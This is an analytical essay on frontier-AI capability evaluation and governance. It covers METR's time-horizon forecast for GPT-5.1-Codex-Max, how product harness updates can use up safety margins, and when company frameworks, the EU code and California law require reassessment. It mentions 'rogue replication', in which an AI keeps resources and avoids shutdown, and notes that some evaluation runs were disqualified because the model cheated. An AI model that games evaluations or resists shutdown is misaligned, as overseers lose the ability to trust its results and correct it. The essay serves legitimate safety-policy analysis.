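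METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually explicit about what its conclusion depends on. METR considered two dangers: that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down. It concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to pose either danger in the following six months, provided that existing trends held.

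GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with the trend. METR then repeatedly resampled its data. For each sample, it calculated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over several years and projected that growth forward from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It started the projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Since other reasonable methods could give somewhat higher figures, METR adopted an upper bound of 20 hours.

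METR judged that even an agent at the 20-hour level would not be capable enough to pose either danger. It would still fail half the time on a project that takes an expert 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, and would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests. So 20 hours is a bound on the forecast, not a capability threshold. METR said only that the threshold is higher.

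The forecast was about OpenAI's future models, but the same bound can also be applied to an unchanged model in a better harness. The upper end of the interval is 350 minutes, so a product would have to multiply the model's time horizon by about 3.4 to reach 20 hours. METR saw no sign of such a harness. Codex and a simple harness with automatic compaction both appeared to do worse than METR's own.

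Results on AI research tasks are some reason to be cautious about that check. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents can improve language models by training them further, which is closer to the first of METR's two dangers than most software tasks are. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better in Codex than in OpenCode, and its results kept improving for up to ten hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's levelled off after about five. These results don't contradict METR's, because METR compared Codex with a different harness, but they suggest that a product that does badly on METR's tasks may still be good for automating research.

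### Product updates that would break METR's conditions

METR based its conclusion on the time horizon and on the assumption that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough, no unusually large increase in computing power, and no "risk-critical changes to affordances", meaning changes to what the model has access to or is allowed to do. METR also took several statements from OpenAI on trust, including that OpenAI had shared any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that the model did not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

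METR did not list which affordances it considered risk-critical, but the two dangers suggest what they might be. To replicate on its own, an agent needs to keep running, obtain money or computing power, and avoid being switched off. Codex's later ability to schedule its own work and resume it days afterwards is directly relevant to these needs, as would be a plugin that let an agent spend money or rent servers. Either could make the old conclusion doubtful without increasing the agent's time horizon.

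For automated AI research, the features to watch are those that let many agents work on one research programme and remember its results. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million. That is good evidence about one agent working for longer, but much weaker evidence about the hundreds of coordinated subagents that Claude Code has offered since May 2026, because subagents can divide the work. Access to a company's computing cluster would matter even more, though a company is more likely to give agents that access internally than to sell it.

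Some updates would instead make OpenAI's statements out of date. If its engineers had built a much better internal harness in January 2026, the November statement about sharing such tools would no longer have been useful, even though it was true when OpenAI made it. A permission mode that let the model approve its own actions could also make the statement about human oversight out of date, if OpenAI's staff used that mode for security work.

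Most updates would break none of these conditions. Voice calls and display fixes don't affect them. A better search tool or more careful compaction might raise the time horizon, but it would still be below 20 hours. An evaluator can therefore count gains in skill against the margin, but the claim no longer holds once an update adds a risk-critical affordance, however wide the margin is.

METR's projection ran to April 2026, the month of OpenAI's large Codex update. It is a matter of judgment whether that update would have broken the condition on affordances. An agent with a command line and a network connection can already schedule a job or call an outside service if it is capable enough, so the update may have done more to make these things easier than to make them possible. But METR's report doesn't settle the question, and readers get little warning from a condition they can't apply to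 the product's changelog.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose that a developer can express performance on a scale where improvements multiply, such as time horizon. Call the threshold T and the upper estimate of the model's present performance U. If harness improvements multiply performance by g in each period, then after n periods the upper estimate has grown to U × gⁿ. The claim of inability holds as long as this is below T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of periods until the two are equal:

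n = ln(T/U) ÷ ln(g)

If the threshold were twice the upper estimate and harnesses improved performance by a factor of 1.5 every six months, the margin would last ln(2) ÷ ln(1.5) ≈ 1.7 six-month periods, or about ten months. The table gives the duration for other hypothetical values.

| Growth in performance every six months | Threshold 1.5 times the upper estimate | Threshold 2 times | Threshold 4 times |
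|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 13 months | 23 months | 46 months |
| Factor of 1.5 | 6 months | 10 months | 21 months |
| Factor of 2 | 3.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Doubling the room below the threshold adds a fixed amount of time, so it doubles the margin's duration only if the ratio was 2 to begin with. The growth factor matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it. If it is 1, as the Qwen Code experiment would suggest for bug repairs, the margin never runs out. The calculation should not use a factor below 1, because attackers can keep using an old version when a new one is worse.

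In the formula, how long the margin lasts also depends on the choice of U. With METR's 20 hours as a stand-in for the threshold and the same invented growth factor of 1.5, the margin lasts about 30 months starting from the estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, but about 18 months starting from the upper end of the interval.

METR also reported an estimate under more generous scoring, which counted 14 runs as successes that it had marked as failures because the model cheated, and removed seven tasks that seemed faulty. The estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval that reached 17.4 hours. Starting from 17.4 hours, a margin below 20 hours lasts only two months. That is too pessimistic, because METR had good reasons to disqualify the cheating runs and considered even this result far from concerning. Still, scoring decisions changed how long the margin lasts by more than a year, with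 no change to the harness.

For a test with a maximum score, the formula needs a different scale. The invented developer's agent can't keep raising its score by half every six months, because it would soon have to solve more than 50 challenges out of 50. One remedy is to apply the growth factor to the odds of success, which are the number of challenges solved divided by the number failed. If the developer ignores test error, the odds are 13 to 37 now and 20 to 30 at the threshold. The odds would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 to reach the threshold, so the margin lasts between nine and ten months at the same growth factor. The formula gives about six months when applied to the scores themselves. Neither choice is obviously right, so a margin expressed in months is less exact than it appears.

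### When the improvement comes all at once

The formula assumes smooth growth, but products improve in steps, through releases. In the invented case with a ratio of 2 and a growth factor of 1.5, three months of smooth growth raise performance by a factor of 1.22, well within the margin. The company then ships a feature that multiplies performance by 1.8, equal to almost nine months of growth under the formula. The total increase is now a factor of 2.2, so the claim is false seven months before the developer expected to review it.

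A safety margin can be exceeded early even if the developer correctly forecasts the average rate of improvement. For example, growth by a factor of 1.5 every six months compounds to a factor of 2.25 a year. If the whole year's gain comes from one feature, it exceeds a safety margin of a factor of 2 as soon as that feature ships, which could be in the first week.

Measured gains are often this uneven. The cropping tool and container that nearly tripled Claude Opus 5's score on specialised charts are an extreme example, but small changes can also have uneven effects. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared two almost identical prompts for an agent based on Codex. The revised prompt raised average scores in all four configurations tried on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line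 tasks, scores changed only slightly and in both directions, so a developer that tracked its margin with Terminal-Bench alone would have seen almost no improvement.

The rate of improvement can also change. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both figures track successive new models, so they don't measure how fast harnesses improve. But if harness gains also accelerated by 40%, a margin meant to last ten months would last about seven.

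The hardest case is a feature that makes a task possible for the first time. If an agent scores zero because it has no network access, U is zero and the formula gives an infinite margin, which disappears when someone turns the network on. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing the agent with every tool an attacker might plausibly add, but only for the tools the developer thinks of.

To allow for jumps, a developer can base its margin on both the average rate of improvement and the largest single gain it considers plausible. In the invented case, covering one jump of 1.8 as well as six months of ordinary growth takes a ratio of 2.7 instead of 1.5. With the larger margin, the developer will have to apply strong safeguards to models that may not need them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that its models were close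 to a threshold, but also could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction, and would choose to add the safeguards anyway.

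## When company frameworks and laws call for a new assessment

A safety margin helps little if a product update can use it up without anyone checking. The largest developers publish frameworks that describe when they will reassess a model, and rules in the EU and California have set further conditions since August 2025. These texts were written mainly for new models, so how they apply to an old model in a better product depends on the exact wording of a few phrases. The Codex update of 16 April 2026 is a good test case because it added computer control, memory, plugins and self-scheduled work, while most users probably had GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI had tested in March.

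### OpenAI's rule about new features

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. One example is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding "significant new features". Such a change counts only if it makes the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". Another is an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it.

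A product update can therefore require OpenAI to reassess an unchanged model. The company would run its automated tests and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group could either decide whether the model had crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study.

OpenAI also says an old result might stop applying because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. It therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse. It tests with the best harnesses available at the time, allows for the remaining uncertainty, and promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. If the March result was only a lower bound, a better harness in a later update is a reason to measure again. But OpenAI could answer that it had already allowed for such improvements in March.

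Most people would call computer control and weeks of self-scheduled work significant changes, but it is less clear whether they made the March report inapplicable. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.4 as High in biology and cybersecurity. On capability grounds, the company therefore needed a new assessment only if the update gave the model a plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement, or Critical, the next level up, in any of the three fields.

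OpenAI defines several of these levels by what a model can do with tools. In cybersecurity, a "tool-augmented model" reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach Critical by carrying out the whole process of making a threat while connected to laboratory equipment. Whether a model reaches High in self-improvement depends on its impact on OpenAI's own researchers, which depends in turn on the software they use it through. A new harness is therefore relevant to OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI can still argue that GPT-5.4 was too far below them for the April features to matter, and the model's low scores on OpenAI's internal research problems support that argument.

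The report on safeguards could go out of date separately. One argument OpenAI lists for trusting that a misaligned model won't cause harm is that the model lacks the means to act on the outside world or to persist long enough to do damage. Codex's ability to resume its own work days later would weaken that argument without making the model more skilled. If OpenAI had relied on that argument for GPT-5.4, the April update would have called for a new assessment of the safeguards.

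Reasonable readers could disagree about whether the framework covered the update. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases.

### What triggers an assessment under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, describes how companies can show that they meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

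A signatory makes a full risk assessment before it first releases a model, and reports on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it must choose and justify in its framework. A trigger might be a date, an amount of computing power, a wider group of users or a new affordance. The lighter tests can be automated, and a worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment.

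The company must go straight to a full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks, though it needn't repeat the parts that still hold. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or affordances, such as through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", and a material change in how AI products use the model. Another example is a development that undermines the validity of the earlier tests. A much better harness published by an outsider would probably qualify.

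The company normally has a reasonable time to finish the assessment. But if it deliberately changed the model, it must complete the full assessment before putting the change on the market. If a change to the harness counts as a change to the model, this rule would be very demanding for products that change almost daily.

### Whether a new harness makes a new model

The European Commission's code can be read as either requiring a new assessment or not. Its safety chapter applies to models, not AI systems, and Codex is a system. But the code also says companies should consider the surrounding software and the computing resources available to the model, as far as they can foresee them. They must also monitor their models inside their own products.

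The glossary is the strongest evidence that a harness change can count. It treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of a model, and references to a model cover whichever versions are relevant. By that definition, GPT-5.4 with 90 new plugins was a new version of the model even if its weights hadn't changed. The code's list of affordances and other sources of risk also includes access to other AI models, the ability to run in parallel and the level of human oversight, which covers subagents and permission settings such as Claude Code's auto mode. Better compaction or rewritten instructions fit less easily because they don't give the model access to anything new, but they could still count as a material change in capability if they improved performance enough.

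The April update was therefore probably a deliberate change to a model in the code's sense. Whether it required a full assessment depends on the meaning of "material". Read literally, the code requires a new assessment after any material change in affordances, whatever the effect on risk. OpenAI would then have had to finish the assessment before offering computer control and scheduled work in the EU. EU users had to wait for memory, so the deadline for that feature would have been later. On a looser reading, a change is material only if it weakens the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, and OpenAI could maintain that its March argument still held.

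OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company complies with the code and with California's law, follows the looser reading. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by the AI Act if, for example, the model's use or integration into OpenAI's systems comes to "materially increase risk". Under the code, a material change in use or integration is enough. OpenAI gives one example of a change in capabilities, further training, and omits the code's other two, additional tools and more inference compute.

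OpenAI is also less definite about the lighter tests. The code's signatories commit to running them at trigger points they choose, but OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" do so, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. OpenAI's practice may be stricter than this wording, since a public summary doesn't have to repeat every duty. The document is undated and may be later than the April update.

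### Features that were already planned

A company that closely follows the European Commission's code would have less to reassess after an update, because it would already have tested many of the new features. In a full assessment, a signatory has to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. It also has to match the model's expected use, for example with an equivalent harness and tools. Expected use includes product integrations that the company is planning or considering, as well as those already in use for similar models.

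OpenAI shipped the Codex update six weeks after it released GPT-5.4, so it was very likely already developing most of the update's features when it tested the model. If so, computer control, memory and plugins should have been included in the March tests. OpenAI mentions none of them in its short public descriptions of its self-improvement evaluations, but it may have told the AI Office more than it published.

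This requirement covers only what the company can foresee. OpenAI could hardly have tested in March for a feature that an engineer thought of in May. While a company is still building a feature, it has to approximate the finished version with its own harness.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

The code allows a company to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the code was published. For each risk, the newer model has to meet these conditions:

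- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

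A model that qualifies for the exemption does not need the six-monthly update, outside evaluators or a public summary of its report. The company must still do a new assessment when something has materially undermined its earlier case.

Because the code treats versions with different tools separately, a company might try to use the exemption for a product update. OpenAI could compare GPT-5.4 in the April version of Codex with GPT-5.4 in the setup it tested in March. The result would depend heavily on the benchmarks, and a set of short command-line tasks would probably show no increase. The condition about known differences is a better safeguard because OpenAI knew what it had added, though it would still have had to decide whether the additions materially raised the risk.

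A reference model can also lose its status if a better harness invalidates its assessment. The company would then have six months to find another reference model or complete the work it had skipped for the models it compared with the first one. Meanwhile, those models could stay on sale in products that use the better harness.

### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer that already publishes this information in a system card meets the requirement.

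The Act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This suggests that a modified version means one with different weights. The Act requires each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed substantially enough to need a new report, but sets no threshold itself. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments limited the framework requirement to large developers and required a less stringent report from developers making less than $500 million.

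Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for an assessment of a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first release outside the company. Under version 3.1, published on 17 April, the day after the Codex update, a later version of the model requires another such assessment if Google decides it is a "substantial modification". The later version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that this could materially undermine its case for accepting the model's risks.

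Google checks for such changes after a round of post-training by looking at the new version's general benchmark scores and other characteristics, and it may add quick tests for dangerous capabilities. An update like the one to Codex involves no post-training, so it would not prompt this check. Google does promise additional testing for new versions of a model, but it is doubtful whether an old checkpoint in a new harness counts as a version. Google's glossary describes versions by the training run their capabilities come from and, unlike the EU's code, doesn't mention tools.

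Google relies on other measures for harness improvements. Before release, it tries to test models with the harnesses and computing power that people are likely to use. It monitors models after release, and it may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is too small. For the automation of AI research, it may also use information about how much its own research has sped up, which would reflect better harnesses without any rule about product updates. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", so its trigger based on post-training seems a poor match for this risk.

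The governance framework OpenAI has designated for California's law doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified", and its passage on updating reports applies to models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI appears not to have published a new report on GPT-5.4's capabilities after the April update, so it presumably did not consider the model substantially modified. That view is defensible, given how California's law defines a frontier model. Under it, a company could keep improving a product for years without owing California a new report, as long as it didn't change the model's weights.

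Anthropic used much the same language in its proposal for transparency rules, under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". The same question will probably arise under New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to the April update. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and the EU's AI Act, which may help explain why the laws and frameworks use so many of the same terms.

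### Reassessment by the calendar

A company can avoid arguments about individual features by scheduling assessments at fixed intervals. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations at least every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because staff were still refining their elicitation. Some of the evaluations had also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or picking the best of several attempts. The company decided that the short interval encouraged rushed work and extended it to six months in October 2024.

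From then until February 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had become "notably more capable" than the last model to have one. Anthropic defined this as a gain equivalent to four times as much effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who headed the policy, could also order an assessment at any time.

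The April update would not have triggered this rule when it shipped, but it would have counted towards the six months even if nobody had shown that it was significant. If GPT-5.4 had been Anthropic's model, with its last comprehensive assessment in early March, the next would have been due in early September, and Anthropic would have aimed to finish it within about a month. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.4 from Codex for people signed in with ChatGPT.

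Since February 2026, Anthropic has had a publication schedule instead. Its Risk Reports cover every model it offers to the public, including old ones. They must present evaluations and other relevant evidence for each model, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together. It has not committed to repeating old tests with the latest version of Claude Code. Between reports, it has to publish an analysis of a public model only when it deploys a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A new version of Claude Code that runs the same model doesn't meet that condition, so if Anthropic had shipped the April update, it could have waited for the next Risk Report.

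Anthropic's Risk Reports must also cover any internal model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A better harness could make such research possible.

| Text | Interval | What falls due | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Six months of accumulated improvements | A comprehensive capability assessment | New and existing models |
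| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Three to six months | A published Risk Report | All public models and some internal ones |
| European Commission | Six months | An updated report to the AI Office, based on a full assessment | The company's most capable models on the market |
| OpenAI, for EU purposes | Six months | A decision on whether to update the report | OpenAI's most capable frontier models |
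| California, as described by Davis Wright Tremaine | Three months, or another reasonable period | Disclosure to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers' frontier models |

Both six-monthly schedules have an exception for a company that will release a more capable model within a month. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4. A company that releases models at that pace may rarely have to make a six-monthly update for any model, because each one soon stops being among its most capable. This leaves a gap, because people can keep using an older model while the product around it improves, as they did with GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not have this gap.

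The EU's code and OpenAI's framework also make different exceptions for models that haven't changed. Under the code, a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all the same as before. OpenAI's exception requires only that the model's capabilities have not changed materially. The April update clearly changed GPT-5.4's affordances, so it would have ruled out the code's exception, but possibly not OpenAI's.

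### Who decides whether a change is material

In each of these systems, the developer makes the first judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers an ambiguous case. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves each Risk Report together with the chief executive. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

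Google discloses less about who makes deployment decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer explanation of how Google reassesses new versions of a model. But it objects that the framework doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and that Google still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

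Company staff are best placed to know what is about to ship and how much it improved the model in internal use, but they work for a business that wants to ship it. If they decide an update is too small to matter, outsiders may never learn that they considered the question. OpenAI documents the group's decisions internally and lets employees request a summary of test results, but it promises public information only about "major deployments". Under the EU's code, the AI Office sees the full report on a model, while the public gets at most a summary.

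Regulators can overrule a company's judgment to some extent. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Under the AI Act's original timetable, its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so in April OpenAI had duties under the Act that the Commission could not yet enforce. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A regulator would first have to show that a change was material or substantial, and would need the developer's own data to do so.

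Another provision of California's law could matter more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework. A developer could violate this provision, even if it hadn't modified the model, by repeating an old claim that the model couldn't do something after its staff had found that it could with a new harness. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that hadn't tested the new harness would have a better defence, which gives companies little incentive to test.

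The document that contains a promise may also affect how easily the promise can be legally enforced. OpenAI's commitment about "significant new features" is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI named a different document as its framework under California's law, so a breach of that commitment would probably be harder to pursue as a failure to comply with the legally required framework. Anthropic likewise keeps its legal compliance separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported in December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law. Google appears to use one framework for both purposes, which the GovAI commentator tentatively prefers.

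### Assessments of products and settings

OpenAI has assessed an agent product separately before. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and act on websites. It published a system card for the product and, as a precaution, treated it as having High capability in biology. But OpenAI had also trained a new model for ChatGPT agent, so the new tools were not the only reason for the assessment.

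GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI tested it separately, which comes closer to an assessment prompted by the harness alone. But OpenAI reported these tests in the system card for the model's launch, so it did not have to revisit an earlier conclusion because of a later product update.

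## Whether every product improvement requires the claim to be established again

Company frameworks and laws mostly leave developers to decide which product changes matter. On a strict view, every improvement requires the developer to show again that the model lacks a given capability, because each one may change what people can do with the model. On a lenient view, a well-supported claim of inability already covers later improvements, so none of them requires the developer to revisit it.

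### The case for renewing the claim each time

The argument for the strict view has three premises:

1. The claim that matters for a release decision is about what people can achieve with the model while it is in use.
2. The developer tested the model only with harnesses that existed before release, and relied on a forecast for later ones.
3. An improved product is one of those later harnesses, and people now have it.

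The conclusion is that after each improvement the developer no longer knows what people can do with the model, so it must establish the claim again.

The premises are sound, but they don't show that every product improvement requires the claim to be established again. A developer that left a safety margin has already made an argument about harnesses it hadn't tested. A new harness undermines that argument only if the capability gain is larger than the developer allowed for, or of a kind it didn't consider.

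Developers have better evidence of a feature's effect on the model once the feature ships, because they can run the old tests with it instead of guessing. This is a good reason to check every improvement, but a check may take an hour, whereas a full assessment takes weeks.

Another argument for the strict view is that small gains compound. If 15 updates each improve performance by 5%, a test with 50 tasks will probably miss every one of them, but together they double performance (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one would approve all 15.

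Something like this may have happened on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench, the collection of bug repairs. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), one team entered the same harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three dates, and the agent solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Some of the difference may come from the model, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the five cases where a team resubmitted the same harness and model, the median difference was 5.4 points.

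Small gains don't always add up, as the 35 releases of Qwen Code showed. When they do, a developer can catch them by comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the previous release. The possibility that small gains will add up therefore doesn't mean that every update needs a full assessment.

### Whether the original claim already covers the update

Defenders of the lenient view can point out that, for the purposes of release, an inability claim covers any harness likely to exist while the model is in use. An ordinary product update therefore can't make a true claim false, and if an update does make the model dangerous, the claim was already false when it was made.

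This is right about when the claim is true, but a developer also needs good reasons to believe it, and an update can weaken those reasons. Results from one harness are often poor evidence about the model in general. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings from 22 agent benchmarks would hold up under different test conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, because the benchmarks used too few harnesses. An inability claim depends on a score, not a ranking, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that a developer can't make up for using too few harnesses by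 adding tasks.

*ReCreate* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which one model attempted the same software issues in five harnesses. The model solved 147 issues in the best harness and 184 across all five, but only 52 in every harness. Some of the extra 37 are probably due to luck, since the model would also solve more issues in five runs with one harness than in a single run. Still, an evaluator who used only the best harness and concluded that the model couldn't solve the remaining issues would have been wrong about at least 37 of them.

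### Whether outsiders can build the same thing

Skilled attackers don't have to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI to ship a feature, and if they can easily match the product themselves, an update may add nothing to what they could already do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that a few basic parts provide most of the benefit: a command line, a way to read and write files, and a file of project notes. Further work would then mainly improve safety, convenience and the ease of adding features. This hypothesis fits the results in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, where a harness of roughly 100 lines of Python did almost as well at bug repair as a much larger one.

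That argument is fairly good for claims about skilled attackers, provided the evaluators also built the best harness they could. It is weak for claims about amateurs, such as the invented developer's claim that its model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level. Someone who can't build a harness gains a great deal when a company releases one with a browser, memory and hundreds of coordinated subagents. A 100-line harness may also be enough for repairing bugs but not for carrying out a long attack.

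If outsiders can build harnesses as good as the developer's, a capability claim can go out of date even when the developer hasn't updated its product. The developer then has to track public harnesses as well as its own updates, which makes it harder to justify fewer reassessments.

### How many updates are trivial

Reassessing these products after every change would be unreasonable, because most changes have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. In *Claude Code Release Pulse*, Alejandro AR (2026) sorted 5,132 changelog entries by their opening verb. In July 2025, 41% began with "added". By mid-2026 that share was between 6% and 10%, while the share beginning with "fixed" had stayed at or above 56% since February.

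But an entry's verb is a poor guide to its effect. An April fix in Anthropic's changelog corrected a fault that made Claude Code lose context when a user resumed a large session. Another change, listed as an improvement, stopped the styling code of some web pages from using up the agent's reading allowance before it reached the text. Either change could help an agent finish a long task. Changes to limits can matter too. In November, Anthropic (2026) raised from 10 to 20 the number of messages that a session in its desktop app can send to a user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user.

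Even if only 6% of entries are additions, August 2026, with 735 entries, would have had about 44. Someone has to read them to find the two or three that matter, though reading them is quick.

### The argument that new models matter more

Another argument for leniency is that better harnesses add little compared with better models. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's scaling policy, made a version of this argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), a post defending such policies. Hubinger wrote that with fine-tuning and careful engineering, developers could evaluate capabilities "reliably and robustly".

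The AI researcher David Krueger strongly disagreed in the comments. Krueger wrote that new elicitation techniques arrive often and unpredictably, and that a system with tools and code may be able to do much more than the language model inside it. A developer has advantages that outsiders lack, such as the ability to fine-tune the model, but it is competing with the ingenuity of everyone else. Krueger thought it would take years of research just to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

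Hubinger replied the next day that the statement had probably been too strong and that evaluators should use the best harness they have, but that the problem was "not that bad". The gains from harnesses did not seem large to Hubinger, especially compared with the gains from scaling up models, and chain-of-thought didn't help much on most tasks. Evaluators could also test models directly for abilities that would make harnesses much more effective, such as correcting their own errors. A developer could keep its strongest model in-house, or give it only to a few partners whose harnesses it could examine. Hubinger suggested that once a model passed a threshold for self-correction, its developer should release it only where the developer could evaluate the harness in advance.

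A similar argument broke out under the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* after the release of GPT-5. The post argued that companies move on to the next model before they have learned what the current one can do, so safety tests underestimate the danger. One critic of evaluators pointed to Claude Code and Cursor, another coding product, as proof of how much a good harness adds. METR doesn't build such products, so the critic thought it would either miss what they can do and create false confidence, or have to compete with them and so help the whole industry build stronger agents.

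A defender of METR answered that Claude Opus 4 did nearly as well on SWE-bench with only a command line, scoring 67% compared with 74%. The defender also doubted that the best harness of three years later would help more than waiting six months for a better model. Others in the thread thought the critics had a better case outside programming. After letting a Claude model run a small shop, Anthropic blamed many of the model's mistakes on a lack of scaffolding.

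### What the 2026 evidence does to both sides

On programming, most of the evidence favours Hubinger and METR's defender. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the two commercial products did not beat METR's own harnesses, contrary to the critic's prediction. Changing the model affected scores much more than changing the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects figures in which the score rose by 24 points when one harness moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, and by the same amount when another moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. The harnesses tested with Opus 4 or 4.5 scored within about 4 points of one another.

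Results on the SWE-bench leaderboard are less one-sided. Scores typically ranged over 15.6 points for a single model entered with at least two harnesses, and over 12.0 points for a single harness entered with at least two models. A statistical fit in *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimated that harness effects ranged over 37.6 points and model effects over 47.9. These comparisons are not controlled, since a strong team may choose both a good model and a good harness. The fit also used only 20 combinations of model and harness. Because the figures include weak harnesses, they are better evidence of how much of a model's capability a bad harness can hide than of how much an update can add to a good harness.

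Krueger's worry has held up better outside programming. Starace found a gap of up to 28 points on GAIA and concluded that a score from one harness is not a property of the model. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* found with GPT-5.6 Sol that stronger models still need supplied procedures.

Hubinger's example of chain-of-thought is out of date, since reasoning at length later became a large source of improvement, as Epoch AI's measurements showed. The proposed limit on deployment also no longer matches practice. Models now check and repair their own work well enough for harnesses to make use of this, as Mythos 5 did when it could render its draft of a mechanical part. Under Hubinger's rule, this would be a reason to release such models only with harnesses the developer had examined, but Anthropic sells Claude Code to the public and lets users extend it.

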